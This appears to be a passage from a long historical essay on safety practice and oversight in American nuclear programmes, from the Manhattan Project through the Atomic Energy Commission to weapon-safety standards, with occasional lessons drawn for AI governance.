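Very few people could check the work. Bethe, Konopinski and Teller were highly qualified and free to contradict each other, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior overseers, saw the flash at Trinity and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

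Outsiders were in a worse position. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. His warning reached Groves, and LA-602 appeared five months later, though nobody has shown that the warning prompted it. The government declassified LA-602 in 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

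Until then, the public mostly heard the conclusion without the reservations. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller went further in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, crediting Konopinski with proving that such a reaction "could not spread under any circumstances". Yet the secret report that Teller had signed ended by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

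### Radiation limits and the people exposed

The project's doctors had to protect thousands of people who would work with radioactive material, including plutonium, which chemists had first identified in 1941. Stafford Warren, a radiologist, led the medical programme, which took several of its safety limits from civilian science. The limit for external radiation was 0.1 roentgen a day, which an American committee of physicists and doctors had recommended in 1934. Someone who received that dose six days a week would reach about 30 roentgens in a year, roughly six times what American rules allow workers today.

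The project's doctors used the radium limit as the starting point for a limit on plutonium in the body. Physicists had based the radium limit on women who swallowed radium while painting luminous watch dials in the 1920s, many of whom fell ill or died. The project first allowed five micrograms of plutonium in the body, then cut this to one in 1945 after animal experiments suggested that plutonium did more damage in bone than expected.

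At Hanford, safety influenced the layout of the whole site. According to a speaker recorded by the Nuclear Museum, planners used very conservative calculations of what a reactor accident would do and put the facilities about a mile apart in a remote location. The spacing was also meant to let the other plants keep running if one melted down.

To enforce the plutonium limit, doctors had to estimate how much plutonium a worker had absorbed, and they hoped to do this from urine samples. To learn how the amount in urine related to the amount in the body, they injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients between April 1945 and July 1947. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized at Oak Ridge after a car accident. A federal advisory committee that investigated the experiments in the 1990s found that, with one possible exception, the patients had not given informed consent. The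 word "plutonium" was secret at first, so doctors could not have explained the injections properly. But wartime pressure cannot excuse most of the injections, because 15 of the 18 took place after Japan had surrendered.

The people downwind of the Trinity test did not consent either. Two Los Alamos physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned that radioactive dust could fall on nearby communities. The project sent out monitoring teams and had soldiers ready to evacuate people, but Groves wanted secrecy, and nobody warned the residents. On 16 July 1945 the monitors found their highest readings about 20 miles from the explosion. They evacuated nobody, and the army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

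Five days later, Warren told Groves that the dust had been a serious hazard and that the site was too small for another test of that size. He recommended a site with nobody living within at least 150 miles. The next American tests took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, after the navy had moved the inhabitants away. Warren's advice shows that the project's own experts could recognize and report a failure, but the people who had breathed the dust could not read it. Even the test director's report, written in 1945, had no unclassified version until 1976. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) cites that version. Congress did not extend federal compensation to people downwind of Trinity until 2025.

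### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The laboratory's experiments with nearly critical plutonium were much more dangerous for the people who performed them. Plutonium becomes critical when each splitting nucleus causes, on average, one more to split, so that the chain reaction sustains itself. Surrounding the metal with material that reflects neutrons back into it lowers the amount of plutonium needed to reach that point. To measure this effect, physicists added reflectors by hand until the assembly was almost critical.

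On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core of about six kilograms, with only a guard present. He dropped a brick onto the assembly, and the reaction briefly ran out of control, giving him a lethal dose of radiation. He died 25 days later, aged 24.

Los Alamos set up a committee to review the accident and tightened its rules. Each such experiment now required at least two people and two instruments that gave an audible warning, and the participants had to plan the procedure and how to respond to possible emergencies. The laboratory also began to discuss remote control, but it still let physicists assemble cores by hand.

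Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to lower a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over the same core. The usual method used spacers to stop the beryllium from closing completely. Slotin had removed them and was holding the gap open with a screwdriver. Seven other people were in the room when the screwdriver slipped. The gap closed and the core became critical. Slotin pulled the beryllium away, but he died nine days later.

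After this second death, Los Alamos ended hands-on work of this kind and built a facility where operators stood about a quarter of a mile from the core. This standard was much better than the one from 1945 because it no longer depended on a skilled and confident man obeying a procedure. The laboratory could probably have adopted it sooner. The physicist Enrico Fermi had reportedly warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing these experiments. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, which suggests that habits from the wartime rush continued after the war.

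### Compartmentalization

Groves's main rule for protecting secrets was compartmentalization, which meant that people should know only what they needed for their own work. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Even among the scientists who gathered at Los Alamos in April 1943, few had a sense of the whole programme. Robert Serber, who did, gave introductory lectures on the physics for the rest (*Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, Physics Today). Oppenheimer then kept discussion inside the laboratory fairly open, against the spirit of Groves's rule, which probably helped the ignition calculation.

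At Oak Ridge, secrecy nearly caused an accident. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that a colleague had visited the plant and found workers preparing to store enriched uranium in dangerous ways. The workers didn't know what the material was for. Their officers knew roughly how much a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons and makes a much smaller amount dangerous. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain this and to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the process worked. The officer in charge agreed, and the plant changed its designs. Safety improved because Los Alamos had the knowledge and standing to challenge the plant, and because secrecy was relaxed.

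### The scientists who objected

Some scientists in Chicago worried about what would happen after the bomb worked. In June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck finished a report that argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee believed that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely and international control harder. It suggested demonstrating the weapon first in a desert or on a barren island.

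The army classified the Franck Report top secret, and the government released it only years later. Compton passed it to the War Department with a note criticizing it for leaving out the lives the bomb might save. He and Oppenheimer also sat on a panel of four scientists that advised the government on how to use the bomb. The panel saw no technical demonstration likely to end the war and recommended direct military use. CERN Courier describes the two men as mediators between their colleagues and political leaders who wanted the advantage of sole possession of the bomb.

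Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American programme by drafting a letter to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein, wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, had 70 signatures and asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. It had got no further than the secretary of war's office when Hiroshima was bombed, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

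It is hard to know how many colleagues agreed with Szilard. In July 1945, Compton had 150 scientists in Chicago polled on how the bomb should be used. The most popular answer, chosen by 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, an option that could be read in several ways. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. Opinion at the other sites is harder to gauge because compartmentalization kept Szilard from canvassing them openly. Teller said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos. Neither the report nor the petition had any legal force, so officials could reject their arguments without answering them.

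### A race with nobody else in it

The scientists had begun work because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale programme, mainly because a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Allies did not know this until later, and found strong evidence of this in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg.

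Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a discussion.

The work continued for several reasons. Most employees did not know the project's purpose or what the mission had found. The country was still fighting Japan, and a military committee had considered the Japanese fleet as a first target as early as May 1943. Wellerstein stresses the project's momentum. It began as a deterrent against a German bomb, but as more money and effort went into it, people came to assume the United States would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one. Many scientists also simply wanted to finish the work. Oppenheimer told colleagues in November 1945 that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity".

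No one outside the project was ever required to ask whether the original reason for it still held. Wellerstein notes that fewer than a dozen people were allowed to decide wartime policy on the bomb. A formal review might well have approved the switch to Japan as the target, but someone would have had to defend the change.

### How good a model is it?

The Manhattan Project's admirers can fairly say that its scientists took an extreme risk seriously and settled it with a careful calculation during a war. They can add that its radiation monitoring was probably better than what most American workers had at the time, since no federal agency oversaw general workplace safety until the 1970s. Its critics can point to the injections, the unwarned ranchers, the second death from the same plutonium core and the suppressed dissent.

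Both descriptions are accurate, because the project was most careful about dangers to itself. Igniting the atmosphere would have killed its leaders along with everyone else, and a chain of reactor accidents at Hanford would have ended plutonium production. Fallout on a ranch or plutonium in a patient's bones did much less to delay the bomb, and secrecy kept the victims from complaining. The dose limits fit this pattern less well because they mainly protected workers, although the project was short of skilled staff and so also had reason to keep them healthy.

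Wellerstein objects that secrecy took priority over everything else. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief organizer of wartime science, told him that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, so the first money came from a special presidential fund. Bush estimated that the project would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, and later let in a small group mainly to approve the spending and keep the others quiet. Despite this secrecy, Soviet spies got deep inside the project. Officials also gave so little thought to the post-war world that the United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy.

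He was writing in 2013, before the current proposals for AI, about casual demands for a "new Manhattan Project" for everything from solar power to cancer. He would consider another one only if there were a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. People who want such a project for AI generally believe they face a threat of that size. Szilard believed the same in 1939, and the programme he helped to start gave him no reliable way to learn when he was wrong.

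## The Atomic Energy Commission and the decisions of 1946

At the end of 1945 the United States had a working atomic industry but no peacetime law for running it. In 1946 the great powers failed to agree on an international authority to govern the technology, and Congress moved the American programme from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Until 1974 the AEC made the material for bombs, promoted nuclear power and judged the safety of both.

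### The plan for international control

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, did most of the work. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted much of the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

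The consultants did not think inspections would be enough because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory summarizes the argument, inspectors who did no nuclear work would not know enough to recognize new threats. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own every uranium mine and refinery, run its own reactors and do research, including research on weapons. Countries could operate power plants, but only with the authority's licence and under its inspection. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed.

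The plan relied on an unproven technique called denaturing. Oppenheimer hoped that adding another isotope, a variant of the same element, would make reactor fuel useless for bombs and therefore safe for countries to have. The report acknowledged that a skilled effort could remove the added isotope. Other scientists and General Groves soon attacked the idea, and denaturing never worked well enough to separate civilian from military uses.

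President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote important parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) compares the three proposals in search of lessons for AI.

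| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines and refineries | The UN authority owns them | Private industry can run them under UN licence or inspection | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | The United States gives them up at the end | Their owner destroys them within three months |
| Response to cheating | Openness gives other countries early warning | "Swift, and sure" punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | National courts punish offenders, and the veto remains |

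Baruch also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium and atomic facilities. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared this to asking to see all of an opponent's cards before deciding whether to keep playing. In his comparison, the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium reserves.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

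### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, any of which might have been enough to defeat it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials supported international control only weakly, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Even two sincere governments would have struggled with inspection, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found the sites American bombers would need to hit.

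Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered very little. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it cast a veto.

Secrecy made American thinking worse. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty. He relied partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, so people who disagreed with him could not see his evidence. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The armed forces were also poorly informed about the American stockpile. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, but even at the end of that year the United States had only about seven.

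More openness might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that even better policymaking would probably have failed unless US-Soviet relations had been radically different. They also warn that this is a single case and that much less is known about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The case is good evidence that secrecy can mislead the government that imposes it, but weaker evidence of how secrecy affected the negotiations.

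AI researchers mostly use the Baruch Plan as a warning. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, including one that says rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. States accepted something like this in 1957, when they created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer had imagined. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, draws a similar lesson from the agency's history, that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

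### What Congress gave the AEC

While diplomats argued about international control, Congress was deciding who would run the American programme. The army backed the May-Johnson Bill, which would have kept a strong military role. Most atomic scientists opposed the bill, though Oppenheimer, Bush and Conant did not. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies pushed public opinion towards the military, and the final law was a compromise.

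The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made up of five civilians appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private companies could run these plants only as contractors.

The armed forces kept a great deal of influence. A serving or retired officer had to head the AEC's weapons division. The AEC also had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee thought relevant to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or the navy could take the dispute to the president. The president also set how much fissionable material the AEC had to produce each year. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces held nearly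 all the finished weapons, although only the president could authorize their use, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The AEC set and enforced its own safety rules. Its contractors had to obey them and admit its inspectors, and it could take material back from anyone who broke them. But the law provided no outside inspector for the AEC's own plants. An agency with a production target from the president therefore decided how much safety the work required, and could decide when safety was slowing the work too much.

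Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. The committee had exclusive control of atomic legislation and access to secret information, so it was much better equipped for oversight than the few members of Congress who had known about the Manhattan Project. But it also enthusiastically promoted nuclear power and weapons, and it often complained that the AEC moved too slowly.

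### Information that was secret from birth

McMahon's first draft would have restricted technical information but not basic science. Congress found the two hard to separate, and the spy scandal made it less willing to try. The final law created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

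Restricted Data is secret without an official having to decide to classify it, unlike ordinary government information. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that it is "born classified", and the government can only choose whether to release it. The rule also covers private work. If a chemist at a private company in 1947 had thought of a cheaper way to enrich uranium, her notes would have been Restricted Data as soon as she wrote them, even if she had never seen a government document.

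The government's power to enforce this against the press remains uncertain. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

The last part of the definition harmed safety the most. It covered power reactors as well as bombs, so in the early years engineers without a security clearance could not properly examine the reactors' design. The AEC released much of this information in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build power plants.

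### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The AEC began with cautious advisers. In 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under Edward Teller, who had raised the question of igniting the atmosphere five years earlier. In 1950 the committee proposed a simple rule for how far a reactor should be from the nearest homes:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*,

where *R* is the distance in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 10,000-kilowatt reactor would need one mile. A large modern power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so it would need 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles. No company could afford to buy that much land near its customers. Engineers offered strong containment buildings instead, and the AEC accepted these as a substitute for distance.

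The conflict sharpened after the U.S. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The new law let private companies own reactors and set up a system of licences, construction permits and hearings. The AEC now had to help a new industry grow while deciding which of its reactors were safe enough to build.

In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental fast reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote in a letter that they lacked the evidence to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC issued a conditional construction permit anyway and at first withheld the letter from the public. The companies still needed a separate licence to operate the reactor, and the Supreme Court accepted this two-step procedure in 1961. But by then they had spent a great deal on the site,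 which made it harder to refuse the licence. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Congress responded to the dispute in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent and requiring it to publish its reports on proposed power reactors. The committee still couldn't veto a permit, but the AEC could no longer overrule it in private.

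### Accident estimates and the liability cap

Companies also wanted to know who would pay for a disaster. The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from a serious accident and published the result in March 1957 as WASH-740. WASH-740 considered a reactor 30 miles from a city of a million people. In the worst case, in which half of the radioactive fission products escaped, it estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

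Experts' guesses at the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. With 100 reactors and 3,400 deaths per release, the average would be between 3.4 deaths a year and about one every 3,000 years. Congress could not tell from so wide a range whether reactors were safe enough.

Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Later in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would pay up to $500 million more and nobody would owe anything beyond that. The total of $560 million was 8% of the property damage in the worst case.

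The cap was defensible. Without it, an accident would probably have bankrupted the power company, and victims might have received even less. Manufacturers also said they would not build reactors without protection. But the law removed a check on safety, because an insurer who had to cover the full loss would have had a strong reason to inspect reactors and charge more for dangerous ones.

In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven updated the study for larger reactors, and the worst-case estimate rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC chose not to publish the update, and the public saw the papers only in 1973.

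### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace the water quickly or the fuel may melt. As reactors grew larger, engineers realized that a melted core might also break through the containment building, so the emergency system became essential.

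In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor. Most of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe before it reached the core. The model was too small and simple to prove that a real system would fail, but the tests cast doubt on the computer codes that predicted success. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules without first holding a public hearing.

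The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based near Boston, and local environmental groups challenged the rules. The AEC held hearings from January 1972 into 1973, producing a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Critics could question the AEC's witnesses and obtain internal documents. Several researchers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the interim rules. The hearings also drew attention to the AEC's research priorities, since its reactor division had favoured a new type of reactor over safety work on the types companies were already building.

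In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter rules, which lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). The rules also limited how much of the metal could react with steam, because the reaction makes the tubes brittle. This was a proper safety standard, with a numerical limit, a required method of calculation and the possible loss of a licence. Larger tests several years later showed that the cooling worked better than the rules assumed. The AEC may have been right about the reactors, but in 1971 it did not have good evidence for its confidence.

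By then the AEC had lost the trust of many people outside the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and a separate energy agency took over research, promotion and the weapons plants. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The AEC's double role was one reason for the split. Another was that, after the oil crisis of 1973, the government wanted an agency to develop other kinds of energy.

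### The plants that had no outside regulator

The NRC had no authority over the weapons plants, so the agency that ran them continued to judge their safety. The results were much worse than anything at an American power reactor.

In December 1949, the AEC and the air force deliberately released radioactive iodine at Hanford to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Workers processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, which released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 over the surrounding country. By comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 15 curies. Nobody warned the people living near Hanford, and they learned of the experiment only in 1986.

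Hanford also stored its liquid waste in 177 underground tanks, many with a single steel wall. In 1973 one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons over several weeks before the operators realized it. The government later counted 67 tanks as known or suspected leakers.

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and again in 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists tested the soil outside the plant and found plutonium, much of it from leaking waste drums and not from the fire. The scientists found the contamination because they took samples where the AEC had not been looking. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

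In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee opened a weapons plant at Oak Ridge to outside oversight by ruling that the hazardous waste law applied to it. The judge rejected the government's claim that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 drew attention to America's ageing military reactors, and in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

The board has five civilian members and a technical staff with access to classified information. It makes recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must say publicly whether he or she accepts them, and it reports severe and immediate dangers to the president. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant. In 1994, for example, it recommended that the department make safe the plutonium left in unstable forms when production stopped. The department agreed but took years longer than planned. In 2018 the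 department tried to restrict the board's access to information, until Congress strengthened the board's legal rights the next year.

### Military control, secrecy or self-judgement?

These failures may have happened because soldiers were in charge, because the work was secret, or because one body judged its own performance. Four cases help distinguish between these explanations.

| Case | Military command | Mostly secret | Promoter or operator judged safety |
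| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallout from the Trinity test, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanford and Rocky Flats under the AEC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permit for the reactor near Detroit, 1956 | No | No | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | No | No |

Poor safety clearly did not require military command, since civilians ran the AEC. But the military's demand for plutonium set the pace at Hanford, so civilian control did not remove military pressure. Poor safety did not require classification either, since the AEC could hide an awkward letter about a commercial reactor without treating it as a military secret.

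Self-judgement fits the first three cases but not Three Mile Island, where part of the core melted at a plant that the independent NRC had licensed. A presidential commission severely criticized the NRC's attitude to safety, so separating the regulator from the promoter had not made it competent. Because all four cases are failures, the table can show that a condition was not necessary for failure, but not how much it raised the risk.

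Changes within a single institution are better evidence. The AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power when it tightened the cooling rules in 1973, but its critics could now read its documents and question its experts. At the weapons plants, independent soil tests, lawsuits and a criminal investigation forced changes that decades of internal inspection had not. The end of the Cold War also helped, because the government no longer needed new plutonium.

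So self-judgement caused most of the damage, and secrecy prolonged it by keeping out the people who could have corrected it. The safety board offers a partial remedy, since its staff can see secret information without working for the department they examine. The same issue has returned with AI. Critics complain that the NSA both sets and applies its own classified threshold. A civilian agency would face the same objection if it also had no outsiders checking its work.

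## Safety standards for nuclear weapons and naval reactors

The plants that made material for American bombs had a poor safety record, but the military programmes that used the material set some of the strictest technical standards of the Cold War. Weapon designers had to ensure that a bomb in an accident had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. The navy ran more than a hundred reactors, and the admiral in charge said they had never had a reactor accident. The navy applied its standards from the start, but thousands of weapons that fell short of the weapons programme's own standards stayed in service for more than twenty years.

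### Always and never

A government wants a nuclear weapon that always explodes when ordered to and never explodes otherwise. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) credits this description to the journalist Eric Schlosser, whose book *Command and Control* is a history of nuclear weapon accidents. The two requirements conflict because every switch that blocks an accidental explosion is also a part that could fail in a war.

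Early bombs mostly avoided the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because the crew kept the nuclear core in a separate container and inserted it during flight. A crash before then could set off only the bomb's ordinary explosive. In the late 1950s the armed forces moved to sealed weapons, which hold the core and the explosive in one case. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, explains that these were easier to maintain, and that missiles needed them because nobody can insert a core into a warhead in flight. But a sealed weapon always contains everything needed for a nuclear explosion. Crawford (2023) points out that the military had relied mainly on a locked vault for protection, whereas designers could now build protection into the weapon itself.

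One such protection is one-point safety. In an implosion bomb, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds the metal core and has to go off on all sides at almost the same moment to squeeze the core evenly. If a bullet or a fire sets off the explosive, it usually does so at one point, which squeezes the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at any single point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The nuclear design must meet this standard without relying on a separate safety device. Even in a one-point-safe weapon, the ordinary explosive can scatter plutonium.

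### The accident at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) describes how both bombs were set to "safe", but the crash triggered steps that normally required a person to act. The first bomb's parachute opened, part of its arming sequence ran, and it landed almost intact. The second broke apart, and the impact left it in the "armed" setting, according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*. Neither bomb's conventional explosive went off.

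Parker Jones supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for making a weapon's parts work together. In 1969, he reviewed the accident and noted that three of four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), and that only a low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

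The number of safety devices had made the bomb seem safer than it was. The aircraft's break-up pulled the bomb free and let it fall under its parachute, much as a deliberate release would have, so a single event got past several of the devices at once.

Two more B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed, one near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and the other near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Both crashes spread radioactive material, and the Pentagon ended airborne alert after the second.

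### The Walske criteria

In March 1968, two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske set numerical limits on the danger. He chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Pentagon dealt with the AEC. Under the Walske criteria, the chance that a weapon explodes before anyone has launched it must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, meaning the storage, transport and handling that its designers expect
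- one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike

Officials had earlier considered a much looser standard than Walske's. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, a Sandia study had assumed it would be acceptable for accidental nuclear explosions to kill about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. Hellman does not endorse the comparison. The public had no say in Walske's limits either, because his letter was classified.

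By 1972 Sandia had designed a system, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), that could meet the criteria. A barrier around the parts that fire the weapon keeps out stray electricity, for example from lightning or a damaged cable. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links, and each blocks it until the right signal arrives. One strong link needs a coded signal from the operator, which an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The other responds to the motion of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration or a bomb's spin.

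Strong links can survive severe accidents, but any switch will fail if it gets hot enough. The weapon therefore also contains a weak link, a part that is essential for a nuclear detonation and breaks permanently at a lower temperature. In a fire, the weak link should disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

Analysis and tests gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

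1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A single switch that reliable would be almost impossible to verify. Wolfgang estimates that the tests would require tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than anyone would make for the weapons themselves. But the multiplication works only if the two links are independent. If a shared cause, the kind that made Goldsboro dangerous, defeats both links in one accident in 10,000, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

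### What the odds mean for real weapons

Suppose that a country has 10,000 weapons and all of them meet the criteria. In normal conditions, the chance that any of them explodes by accident during its lifetime is at most

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000.

The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that met the criteria, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been at most

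32 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/31,250.

Some accidents involved several weapons (four each at Palomares and Thule). An average of four would raise the chance to about 1 in 7,800.

These odds cannot be assumed for weapons built before the criteria, because their designers had not worked to such a limit and had no strong or weak links with which to meet it. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that is weak evidence that the older weapons met the limit. If the chance of an explosion had been 1 in 100 per accident, ten thousand times the limit, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been 0.99³², or 72%. The evidence is weaker still because the core was not in the bomb in several of the accidents.

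Newer weapons are more likely to meet the standard, but nobody can prove that they do. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, called it physically impossible to confirm odds of one in a million for every contingency. Designers had recently begun using faster computers to model weapons in three dimensions instead of two, and found that for some warheads in service, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than they had believed.

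### Coded locks

Unlike strong links, which mainly protect against accidents, a permissive action link is a security measure against unauthorized use. It is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

The United States put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe partly because the American bombs on West German fighter-bombers had very few American guards. In late 1960, a senior scientist from Los Alamos advised one American soldier to shoot at the bombs if he feared that someone was about to misuse them, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014). Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were alarmed by what they saw at such bases, and President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962.

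Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, worried that a missing code could stop it from retaliating. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the command kept the code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The air force denied this. The Drell panel found that even in 1990, a missile submarine's crew needed an outside order to launch but could physically launch without an outside code.

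### Why the fixes waited

A presidential task group reported in 1985 that the government had identified ways in 1973 to make older weapons safer but had not begun to modify them until 1984. The group called the delay "distressing". *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) records that in 1974 Sandia had also questioned the safety of weapons aboard bombers on ground alert.

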